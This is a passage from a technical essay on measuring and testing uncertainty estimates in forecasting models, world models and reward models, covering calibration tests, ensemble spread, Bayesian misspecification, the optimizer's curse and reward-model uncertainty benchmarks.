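At each threshold $z$, the term inside the integral is the Brier score for predicting whether the quantity will be at most $z$, so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores over all thresholds. It has the same units as the quantity, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error.

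Many models produce random samples $x_1, \dots, x_N$ instead of a formula for $F$. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, use a version for samples:

$$\big(\text{average of } |x_i - y|\big) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\text{average of } |x_i - x_j| \text{ over all pairs } i \neq j\big)$$

The network is trained with only two samples per prediction, so the formula reduces to the distance from the outcome to the nearer sample, or to zero if the outcome lies between the two. If the samples put a gripper at 10.1 and 10.4 cm and it ends up at 10.6 cm, the score is 0.2 cm. If the spread were huge, both samples would still land on the same side of the outcome about half the time, because they are independent, and they would probably be far from it. If the spread were tiny, the outcome would nearly always lie outside the two samples.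 The average score is lowest when the samples have the same distribution as the outcomes.

However, the CRPS penalizes a wrong spread fairly mildly. If outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a forecast with the right mean and spread scores 0.564 on average. Halving the stated spread raises the score to 0.610, only 8% worse. A model with slightly more accurate means can therefore get a better CRPS than another model even when its spread is far too small, which is one reason to test the spread separately.

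### Stated spread against actual error

If errors follow a bell curve with the stated standard deviation $\sigma$, 68% of outcomes fall within one $\sigma$ of the prediction and 95% within two. A test of coverage counts how many do. Checking both levels helps because errors that are mostly small but occasionally very large can match 68% and miss 95%. But coverage is an average over cases, so uninformative intervals can also achieve it. For example, intervals that contain every possible value in 68% of cases and no values in the other 32% have exactly 68% coverage. Conformal prediction guarantees average coverage, so it has the same limitation.

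The ratio of error to stated uncertainty measures how far the uncertainty estimates are too large or too small overall. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026), which tests the world model of a four-legged robot, divides the mean absolute error by the mean stated $\sigma$. The calibrated value is about 0.80, because values in a normal distribution lie on average $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, standard deviations from the mean. Weather forecasters usually divide the spread of an ensemble by the root-mean-square error of its mean instead. The calibrated value of that ratio is 1, and a value below 1 means overconfidence.

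The ratio needs a correction for small ensembles. The mean of $N$ members has its own random error, so even for a perfect ensemble the average squared error is $1 + 1/N$ times the variance. With five members, the uncorrected ratio would be 0.91.

A worse mistake is to compare the errors with the wrong spread. In the earlier gripper example, the five networks disagreed by 0.14 cm, but the total standard deviation was 0.33 cm because most of the uncertainty was noise. If these numbers are correct, the typical error will be about 0.33 cm. Comparing that error with the disagreement alone would give a ratio of 0.43 and wrongly suggest that the ensemble was badly overconfident.

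Researchers use Spearman's rank correlation between stated uncertainty and actual error to test ranking separately from scale. The correlation is 1 if both put the cases in the same order and around 0 if the two are unrelated. Even a perfect uncertainty estimate rarely gets close to 1, because each error is a random draw. If half of the cases have twice the noise of the others and a model's estimates match both levels exactly, the correlation is only about 0.35. If every case is equally uncertain, the correct estimates are all equal and cannot be ranked.

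Pooling all the steps of rollouts can also inflate the correlation between disagreement and error. Both tend to grow with each predicted step, so the correlation can be high even if disagreement carries no information about which rollouts will go wrong. To rule this out, Singh checks whether disagreement ranks errors better than the step number does, since the step number is known without an uncertainty estimate.

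Rank histograms test the whole shape of an ensemble's predictions. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) explains that the members of a calibrated ensemble are statistically indistinguishable from the truth. If you sort nine forecasts of tomorrow's temperature, the actual temperature can fall into any of ten positions, from below all nine to above all nine. Over many days, each position should occur about 10% of the time. An ensemble with too little spread has too many outcomes at the two ends, which gives the histogram a U shape. Too much spread gives a hump, and a constant bias gives a slope.

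These shapes can be ambiguous. Forecasts that are too warm in half of all places and too cold in the others also produce a U-shaped histogram. A flat histogram does not imply a useful forecast, because nine temperatures picked at random from past years on the same date would also produce one, at least in a stable climate.

### Two outcomes instead of one

Tests with one outcome per input can check only the total predictive distribution, not how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. For example, one coin might be known to be fair, while another has an unknown probability of heads, $\theta$, that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The correct predicted probability of heads on the first toss is 0.5 for both coins, so any scoring rule gives the two predictions the same score for the same outcome.

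A second toss separates them. Two tosses of the fair coin agree with probability 1/2. Two tosses of the other coin agree with probability

$$\int_0^1 \big(\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2\big)\,d\theta = \frac{2}{3}$$

because the result of the first toss is evidence about $\theta$. More generally, the probability of agreement is 1 minus twice the average variance within hypotheses, which is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. That part is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/6 for the unknown one.

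The same test works for reward models if two people vote on each pair. For the gold and silver necklaces, where taste is evenly split, the two votes agree half the time. For the legal arguments in an unfamiliar language, where people prefer the first answer either 90% or 10% of the time, the votes agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Suppose a model outputs 0.5 for 100 pairs and attributes this to not knowing which answer people prefer, as with the legal arguments. About 82 of the pairs should then have matching votes. If only about 50 do, the 0.5 was right but the uncertainty was mostly a matter of taste, so the model attributed it to the wrong source, an error that a single vote per pair could not reveal.

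Ian Osband, Zheng Wen and colleagues turned the idea into a general method in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021). Their networks take an extra random input, $z$, and each value of $z$ stands for one hypothesis about the world. In an ensemble, $z$ would simply be the number of the member. The joint prediction for several labels is

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_\tau) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} p(y_t \mid x_t, z)$$

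Each hypothesis must predict all the labels before the predictions are averaged. A network without $z$ can only multiply its separate predictions, as if every coin were known to be fair. This gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1/1,024, while the correct joint prediction for the coin of unknown bias is 1/11. The log scores are 6.9 and 2.4, although both models predicted 0.5 for the first toss.

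In the benchmark *The Neural Testbed* (2021), the same group found that some popular Bayesian methods made accurate single predictions but poor joint ones, and that the quality of the joint predictions drove success in decision tasks. The inputs need not be identical, but they must be related. If one label contains no information about another, the joint score adds little to the scores for single predictions.

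### How many independent cases?

The standard error of 0.04 in the first example is correct only if the 100 pairs are independent. If they came from only 20 prompts, with five nearly identical pairs for each, the effective sample size would be about 20. The standard error would then be 0.09, and the gap of 0.15 would no longer be convincing.

This mistake is easy to make with world models, because a long recording contains many overlapping stretches. Singh's data consist of ten 20-second episodes with about 1,000 time steps each. They contain about 6,000 different 400-step stretches, but at most 20 that do not overlap. Treating all 6,000 as independent would make the standard errors about 17 times too small. Singh counts only the 20 and estimates the uncertainty of each result by resampling whole trajectories.

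Some comparisons used only four independent trajectories. If two methods were equally good, one would still beat the other on all four with probability one in eight. Singh first found, on four trajectories, that the robot model's error-to-spread ratio was 1.8 times as high on its training data as on new data, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 2.7. When Singh used every episode as new data once, which gave 20 trajectories, the factor was 0.92 and its interval included 1.

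Extra samples from a model cannot replace real outcomes when checking its uncertainty estimates. *Anomalous Diffusion of Tropical Cyclones Observed in Huge Ensembles of Hindcasts* (2026) uses ensembles of 7,424 members to predict the tracks of cyclones. The spread was about 0.9 times the error, and at most forecast lengths the 95% interval for this ratio included 1. An ensemble this large determines the spread very precisely, but it does not add any real cyclones to compare the spread with.

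An interval that includes 1 also does not prove that a model is calibrated. Calibration tests start from the assumption that the model is calibrated and check whether the data contradict it, so they can provide evidence of miscalibration but never establish calibration. If a model predicts 0.8 and the true frequency is 0.75, a test on 100 predictions at the usual 5% level would miss the error about three times in four. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz et al., 2026) warns that its own test of video models, which uses 32 videos per scene, reliably reveals only large errors. Reporting a range of plausible frequencies is more informative. If 79 out of 100 predictions at 0.8 come true, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.87.

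Running many tests raises the chance of rejecting a well-calibrated model. If a researcher tests ten bins separately at the 5% level, a perfectly calibrated model will fail at least one test about 40% of the time.

### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have compared ensemble spread with error for decades, with the unusual advantage of new outcomes every day for the whole planet. Learned weather models are world models without actions. They predict the next state of the atmosphere from the last one or two states, and roll these predictions out to make forecasts of up to 15 days.

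Google DeepMind's FGN (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) represents epistemic uncertainty with four separately trained networks and aleatoric uncertainty with fresh random numbers at each step. Its spread was close to its error at all forecast lengths out to 15 days. The daily version of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence's ACE2.5-ERA5 did about as well in forecasts from 52 starting dates in 2020, a year excluded from its training data. McGibbon and colleagues found that its spread was within 4% of its error from day 3 onwards for every quantity they tested. Its rank histograms were nearly flat, with slightly too many outcomes at the ends for temperature near the ground.

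These results show that learned models can estimate the size of their errors correctly over many steps, but not all of them do. *HRRRCast* (2025), a regional model, had a spread of only about 0.6 times its error. When McGibbon and colleagues trained a version of their model with the CRPS alone, without an extra term for spatial patterns, its ratio of spread to error fell to between 0.75 and 0.89 by day 15. Training on a strictly proper score was therefore not sufficient. In *FourCastNet 3* (2025), the spread was slightly too large for the first 24 hours, then too small, and then about right. A single average over all forecast lengths could have hidden these changes.

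A network's forecasts can have too little spread because it learns the size of its errors from the training data, where they are smaller than on new data. To compensate, Rasp and colleagues use a form of dropout in WeatherNext 3. During training, the samples that the CRPS compares share the same random subset of units, so the network cannot use dropout to produce its spread. In forecasts, each member gets its own subset, which adds to the spread the network learned to produce.

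WeatherNext 3 was better calibrated than both its predecessor and the leading physics-based ensemble when predicting the probability of at least 1 mm of rain in six hours, and it stayed calibrated over all 15 days. Part of this advantage may come from the choice of ground truth, a satellite rainfall product on which one part of WeatherNext 3 had trained. Rasp and colleagues acknowledge that this could have indirectly influenced the part they tested. WeatherNext 3 did worse than its predecessor on the strength and size of tropical cyclones, which are rarer events. Its spread was further below its error, possibly because the larger network had overfitted the cyclone data.

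Good forecasts for each location do not guarantee good joint forecasts. Suppose two towns on the same river each have a 50% chance of 10 mm of rain, and the river floods if both get it. The chance of a flood is 25% if the towns' rainfall is independent and 50% if it always rains in both or neither. Testing each town separately cannot distinguish these two forecasts, so weather researchers also compute the CRPS of totals and maxima over larger areas. WeatherNext 3 did well on this test for rain, although its training objective scores each place separately. But its individual forecasts contain faint hexagonal patterns, and some are too warm or too cold across the whole globe. Rasp and colleagues attribute these artefacts to the training objective, which does not penalize wrong relationships between places as long as each place scores well.

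Calibration over days also did not carry over to years. McGibbon and colleagues took ACE2.5-ERA5, which had passed the tests at ten days, and ran it three times from 1940 to 2025 with the observed sea temperatures. The historical record of each year's average global temperature often lay well outside the range of the three runs, usually above it. The researchers conclude that the ensemble's spread is not yet a usable measure of climate uncertainty.

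## How can a model be confident and wrong?

A model's uncertainty estimate depends on assumptions as well as data. If an assumption is false, the estimated uncertainty can be tiny while the error is large, and more data may shrink the uncertainty estimate without reducing the error.

### No hypothesis is true

Suppose a Bayesian considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 60% of the time, and starts with a probability of one half for each. The coin is in fact fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 60%, because 0.6/0.3 = 2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. A fair coin produces both equally often, so the logarithm of the odds grows on average by

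$$\tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.3} + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.7} \approx 0.067$$

per toss. After 1,000 tosses, the expected log-odds are about 67, with a standard deviation of 20. Log-odds of 67 mean odds of roughly 10²⁹ to 1. The Bayesian now predicts heads with probability 0.6, which is wrong by 0.1. The epistemic standard deviation was 0.15 before the first toss and is now practically zero.

The posterior concentrates on the 60% hypothesis because that hypothesis is closer to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's true probability and its probability under the hypothesis. It is 0.020 per toss for 60% and 0.087 for 30%, and the difference is the 0.067 above. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates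 on the closest hypotheses, even if none of them is true. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for much more flexible models, including regression curves whose shape is not fixed in advance.

Berk found that the posterior may never settle if several hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, examined this case with a fair coin and two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. The tosses contain no evidence for either, so a sensible posterior would stay near one half. But 506 heads in 1,000 tosses, an ordinary result, are enough to give 60% a posterior probability above 0.99. Only 27% of datasets of this size leave both hypotheses above 0.01, and with a million tosses fewer than 1% do. If the hypotheses are 42% and 60%, the first is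 closer to the truth and its posterior eventually approaches 1, but Yang and Zhu conclude that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". After 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis still has a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8% of datasets.

A reward model can also be confident and wrong when it cannot represent the annotators' preferences. Suppose one third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair, which is off by 0.17. More votes concentrate the posterior on those equal scores without reducing the error.

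### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

Bayesian uncertainty estimates have a calibration guarantee. According to *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a section of the documentation for the statistics program Stan, if the true value is a random draw from the prior, a 90% posterior interval contains it 90% of the time. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved a version for forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Such a forecaster must be certain that their forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. This applies to the days with a forecast of 30%, and to any other infinite series of days, as long as each day is chosen without using its outcome.

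Because of this certainty, a forecaster who corrects for a poor record is, strictly speaking, inconsistent. Suppose that over many days 80% of temperatures turn out higher than the forecaster's median. By the forecaster's own probabilities, each temperature had an independent one-half chance of being higher, so the result was an extraordinary coincidence and no reason to raise tomorrow's median. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane replied that consistency was never meant to guarantee much. For example, someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is consistent.

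The theorem describes what the forecaster expects. For forecasts to be calibrated in reality, Dawid requires the prior to cover the process that produces the data. The coin forecaster can meet this requirement by allowing every bias from 0 to 1. With a uniform prior, the forecast after $r$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(r+1)/(n+2)$, which approaches 0.5 for a fair coin.

But Dawid points out that this broader model still fails when each outcome depends on the last. Suppose each day has the same weather as the day before with probability 0.9, and half of all days are rainy. The forecast settles near 0.5 and passes a simple calibration test. But the chance of rain is 0.9 after a rainy day and 0.1 after a dry day, so every forecast is wrong by about 0.4. Even the estimate of the long-run frequency is overconfident. After 1,000 days, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.016, but the observed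 frequency has a standard deviation three times as large because rainy days come in runs. As a result, a 95% interval contains the true value only about 49% of the time. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) warns that when the model is wrong, coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level, even for quantities the model can estimate correctly.

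Dawid doubted that any prior could be broad enough to rule out miscalibration, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none is. For any prior, one can construct a process in which the true chance of rain depends on the forecast. When the forecast $x$ is at most 0.5, the chance is $x + 0.5$, and otherwise it is $1 - x$. It then rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.3 and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 0.7. Meteorologists can ignore this example because the weather does not respond to forecasts. A policy trained against a reward model does respond to the model's scores, though not necessarily in a way that makes them this inaccurate.

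Dawid thought the problem was harmless for a statistical system that people build and use, such as one for medical diagnosis, because its users can compare its predictions with outcomes and replace it when it fails. That works only if they collect the outcomes, because they can't detect the problem from the posterior alone.

### Every member makes the same mistake

Ensembles can be confident and wrong even when no Bayesian calculation is involved. Suppose an answer has a true reward of 2, and five reward models score it 2.7, 3.1, 3.2, 2.9 and 3.1. Each score is the true reward plus a shared bias of 1 and some independent noise. The mean is 3.0 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the ensemble's error is five times its estimated uncertainty. Adding more models with the same bias would average out the noise but leave the mean near 3.

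As with the correlated gripper predictions, the disagreement among the scores reflects only the private noise. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no other statistic of the scores can recover the shared error either. The five scores above fit a true reward of 2 and a shared error of 1 exactly as well as a true reward of 3 and no shared error. To distinguish the two, someone has to measure the answer's quality by other means.

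Ensemble members share errors that come from their common training data and similar designs. If annotators tend to reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, every member learns to do the same from their labels. Bootstrapping does not help, because every resampled dataset contains the same mistake. Members trained on the same data also have the same gaps in coverage, and networks with similar designs tend to make similar predictions in those gaps.

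An ensemble of reward models can also be confident and wrong because its members share a pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to select the best of several answers, then scored that answer with other reward models. Models from other pretraining runs gave the selected answers significantly lower scores than models from the same run did. The gap persisted as the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. In one example, every member of an ensemble gave a good score to a long reply that did not answer the question.

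### Different rewards fit the same data

Sometimes the data do not determine the answer, but training still produces one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are infinite. Some differences between these functions are harmless, such as a constant added to every score for a prompt, but others change which answer is best.

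Suppose that in every training comparison, one answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other, and that annotators, who care only about accuracy, prefer that answer 90% of the time. A reward model that adds up weighted features needs a score difference of 2.2 to predict that rate. It can get this with a weight of 2.2 on accuracy and 0 on length, 0 on accuracy and 2.2 on length, or 1.1 on each. All three make the same predictions on the training data and on any held-out data of the same kind.

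Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes both weights by the same amount at each step here, because the compared answers always differ by the same amount on both features. Every member of the ensemble that starts with both weights near zero therefore ends with both near 1.1. If two answers are equally accurate but one is three units longer, the model gives the longer one an advantage of 3.3 and a 96% chance of being preferred, while the true chance is 50%. If the members' starting weights vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, their estimates of this advantage vary by only about 0.1, and that spread comes from the random starting weights rather than the votes.

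The Bayesian last layer does better in this example. Its posterior stays as wide as the prior for any trade-off between length and accuracy that the comparisons never tested, so its uncertainty about the longer answer is large. A few comparisons in which the shorter answer is more accurate would then correct the weights. This works only if the network has separate features for length and accuracy. If pretraining or fine-tuning has merged them into one, the last layer cannot represent that uncertainty.

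World models can have the same problem. For example, a model could fit the block-pushing recordings of Nam and colleagues well while ignoring the action.

### New cases look familiar

All the methods described so far compute uncertainty from the input, so two situations that produce the same input get the same uncertainty estimate, even if their outcomes differ. Suppose a world model has learned from camera images that a certain push moves a block 10 cm. Someone then polishes the table, which looks the same to the camera, and the block slides 15 cm. Five ensemble members that predict about 10 cm with a spread of 0.2 cm are now wrong by 25 times their spread. The slippery zone in Cao and Bansal's experiment is an example. No calculation from the image could have revealed the first such error in advance, but a system can use that error as evidence afterwards.

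In other cases the inputs differ, but the network discards the difference. Training preserves the features that help to predict the training labels. If all the precedents cited in the training data's legal arguments were real, the presence of citations was a good enough sign of quality. An argument with invented precedents may then have almost the same embedding as a sound one, so a Bayesian last layer or an ensemble of heads would give both almost the same score and uncertainty.

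Separately trained networks are more likely to disagree, because they may preserve different features. Eisenstein and colleagues found that, on two of their tasks, two equally accurate reward models from different pretraining runs picked different best answers out of 16 more than half the time. Some of these differences were probably near-ties between good answers. But the models' rankings also agreed less as training changed the policy's answers, which suggests that disagreement detects part of a distribution shift.

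### The best-looking option is partly lucky

A model can also mislead even when each of its estimates is unbiased and has a correctly stated uncertainty. Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 answers that are all worth exactly 0, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 3.2 on average, so someone who picks that answer expects 3.2 and gets 0. With three such answers the highest score averages 0.85, and with a million it averages 4.9. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

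The effect is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, because the best option is then chosen more often. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler give the expected disappointment for three options as 0.54 if their true values are one unit apart and 0.07 if they are three units apart. The original paper gave the first figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error, so the effect shrinks more slowly than that paper reported.

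An ordinary coverage test does not detect the problem, because an interval of two standard deviations on either side of the score contains the true value for about 95% of the 1,000 answers. For the chosen answer, which is the only one anyone will use, the interval runs on average from 1.2 to 5.2 and almost never contains the true value of 0.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment. Suppose the true values vary around 0 with standard deviation $\tau$, and the scores have errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. If both distributions are bell curves, the posterior mean of an answer's value is

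$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2} \times \text{score}$$

With $\tau = \sigma = 1$, the factor is one half. The scores of 1,000 answers then have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the highest score averages 4.6. The posterior mean for that answer averages 2.3, which is also the answer's average true value. The bias disappears because the posterior mean already accounts for all the scores. The choice of answer depends only on those scores, so knowing which answer was chosen adds no information about its value.

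The argument requires the right prior. If the true $\tau$ is 1 but the calculation uses another value, the predicted value of the chosen answer is wrong:

| Assumed $\tau$ | Factor | Predicted value of the chosen answer | Actual average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| No adjustment | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

In this table, a wrong prior leads to the same choice as the right one, because every score shrinks by the same factor. When the errors differ in size, the adjustment also affects the choice. A score of 5 with $\sigma = 3$ shrinks to 0.5, and a score of 2 with $\sigma = 1$ shrinks to 1, so the option with the lower original score is the better choice.

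The formula also needs the right $\sigma$. Suppose an ensemble's errors have a standard deviation of 1, but its members share almost all of that error and disagree by only 0.2. Using 0.2 for $\sigma$ gives a factor of 0.96 and a predicted value of 4.4 for an answer worth 2.3. Shared error thus removes most of the formula's protection against the optimiser's curse.

### How far do richer priors and more diverse members help?

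The failures in these examples are partly due to poor priors and ensembles that are too uniform. Allowing every bias from 0 to 1 fixes the forecasts for a fair coin, and the uncertainty of a Bayesian last layer with separate features for length and accuracy reflects the fact that the votes cannot separate them. The prior for the optimiser's curse can be estimated from the scores. In the example, they have a variance of 2, and subtracting an error variance of 1 gives the correct $\tau^2$ of 1. Mudd and colleagues (2025) make a related correction less sensitive to the prior by letting the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments. They apply it to online experiments, where companies often use the same data to choose a product change and to estimate its benefit.

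But estimating the prior from the scores works only if the error variance is right. If we subtract an error variance calculated from the ensemble's disagreement of 0.2, the estimate of $\tau^2$ becomes 1.96, which counts nearly all of the shared error as true differences in quality. Afrin and Shihab proved this limit, and no choice of prior width removes it without an outside measurement.

A larger set of hypotheses can even make things worse if it leaves out the relevant one. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted regression models of many sizes, all of which assumed constant noise, to data in which the noise varied from point to point. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to worse and worse models with more and more parameters, even though the data contained no outliers to explain this. Adding parameters alone did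 not prevent the failure, but the paper proposes a repair.

Another approach is to refit the model to many resampled datasets and include the variation between the fits in the uncertainty estimate. *Variational bagging* (2025) proposes this because a wrong model's posterior intervals generally don't have the right coverage. Resampling can correct the width of an interval around the closest wrong hypothesis, but it does not move the interval towards the truth. If the Bayesian who allows only 30% and 60% resampled 1,000 fair tosses, nearly every resample would still overwhelmingly favour 60%.

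For diversity, the most favourable test would use models from different companies, with different data and designs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, took nine language models from seven families and had them judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related. The reference answer was the majority vote of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which gives an effective number of independent votes of

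$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.391). All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%.

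Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and on those pairs the majority answer may be little better than the alternative. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore be reasonable minority opinions. This cannot explain all of the shared errors, since human annotators were worth 5.8 effective votes. On preference pairs from RewardBench, which are closer to a reward model's work, the judges were worth 2.0.

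Better models still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, comparing only models from different developers among 130 models. If the trend has continued, replacing ensemble members with stronger ones will make the ensemble more accurate, but disagreement between members will capture less of the remaining error.

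Averaging diverse judges reduces the optimiser's curse only modestly, because the judges share some of their errors. With 1,000 worthless answers and error standard deviations of 1, averaging four independent judges would reduce the apparent value of the best-looking answer from 3.2 to 1.6. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four real judges reduce error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would, which would leave the apparent value at 2.6. Their estimate may be slightly too pessimistic, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge looks like error shared by all the others.

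They also tested five judges on school mathematics problems with known answers, choosing among 32 solutions from a small language model. The average of the five picked a correct solution on 10% of the test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single judges. It also overstated the quality of its choices by less. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 32. None of the more complex ways of combining the judges picked detectably better solutions than the plain average.

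## How reliable is reward model uncertainty on held-out data?

On held-out data, reward models' preference probabilities have often been close to calibrated, but estimates of their epistemic uncertainty have been less reliable. Good results depend on what counts as the true outcome, since most datasets record one label for each pair of answers even when people disagree about which is better.

### An early test with ensembles

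In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether disagreement within an ensemble of reward models shows which predictions are wrong. Their data were human choices between two machine-written summaries of the same Reddit post, with about 93,000 comparisons for training and 51,000 for testing. Each ensemble member started from the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer, and training adjusted the whole network. In a variant of the bootstrap, each member trained on its own random half of the training comparisons, with each comparison given double weight.

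The ensemble's preference probabilities were well calibrated, even on a separate set of 2,284 comparisons between summaries of news articles. Calibration improved with larger models and more training data. But the reward models agreed with the human choice on only 61% to 65% of the Reddit test pairs, so most of a calibrated model's probabilities had to be fairly close to 0.5.

To test the epistemic part, the researchers used active learning, letting the model's uncertainty determine which comparisons people labeled next. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and added the one with the largest ensemble disagreement to the training set, until it held 4,096 comparisons. If disagreement indicates ignorance, these labels should be more useful than random ones, but the resulting accuracy was not significantly better than with random selection. Choosing the comparison with a predicted probability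 closest to 0.5 did not help either, probably because many of those pairs were close calls, where one more label adds little information.

Active learning can also fail because all comparisons are about equally useful, so Gleave and Irving tested the uncertainty estimates against known probabilities. They trained one reward model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions. The rank correlation between ensemble disagreement and actual error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. They concluded that the uncertainty estimates were better than random but of low quality, since they explained at most 13% of the variance in error.

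A correlation of 0.36 is better than it looks, because even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not reach 1. The highest achievable value for these data is unknown. The failure of active learning is evidence that the uncertainty estimates are unreliable, but only for one task. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues found that a similar method reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of their simulated robotics and Atari tasks.

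Ensembles of thousands of models seem unlikely to be good enough, although Gleave and Irving suggested they might be. A variance estimated from $K$ members has a relative standard error of about $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is 100% for 3 members and 22% for 42, so most of the noise is already gone at 42. If that noise is why small ensembles did worse, even an infinitely large one would reach a correlation of only about 0.37. Gleave and Irving suspected that the main cause was the shared pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues later confirmed that sharing one limits the diversity of reward models.

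### Four methods on the same benchmark

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compared four methods on newer and larger models: an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, a Bayesian last layer and Monte Carlo dropout. The dropout method fine-tunes a language model on the comparisons, without adding a reward head, and computes the reward from how much more probable an answer is under the fine-tuned model than under the original.

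Some of the reward models started from Qwen3, a family of general-purpose language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Others started from Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that its developers had already trained on about 26 million comparisons. The researchers trained the models on three datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench.

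Each method puts an interval around the score of each answer. A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' intervals do not overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all test pairs where the prediction is confident and correct, and the confident-false rate is the share where it is confident and wrong. Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 pairs, and 480 of the correct predictions and 40 of the wrong ones are confident. The rates are then 48% and 4%. Confident predictions are right 92% of the time and the others 67% of the time, so the intervals are informative.

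*RewardUQ* combines these counts into a ranking score:

$$\frac{CT}{T + 0.2\,F} - \frac{CF}{F + 0.2\,T}$$

Here $T$ and $F$ are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ are the numbers of each that are confident. The model in the example scores 480/840 − 40/360 = 0.46. With the same accuracy but zero-width intervals, which make every prediction confident, it would score 0.40. But a model with zero-width intervals that is right on 850 pairs would score 0.50. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore more than make up for intervals that give no information about uncertainty.

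The Bayesian last layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, especially for the Bayesian layer and the heads, which depend on the embeddings of a frozen language model. They did worse than the adapters and dropout when they started from Qwen3, and much better when they started from Skywork. Higher accuracy explains part of this gain, but *RewardUQ* also found a better balance between confident right and confident wrong predictions. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, so they may have underestimated these methods.

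The paper examines calibration most closely for the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. Every method had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 and a bound calibration error below 0.01. An ECE of 0.1 means that predictions miss the observed frequencies by 10 percentage points on average, which is not especially small. The researchers also chose each method's settings from those with an ECE below 0.05 and a bound calibration error below 0.01 on validation data, which favours low values on test data too. Across all the models, the bound calibration error was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter model.

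A low bound error is also easier to achieve than a low ECE. The formula is

$$\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\max\big(\underline{p}_m - f_m,\; 0\big)$$

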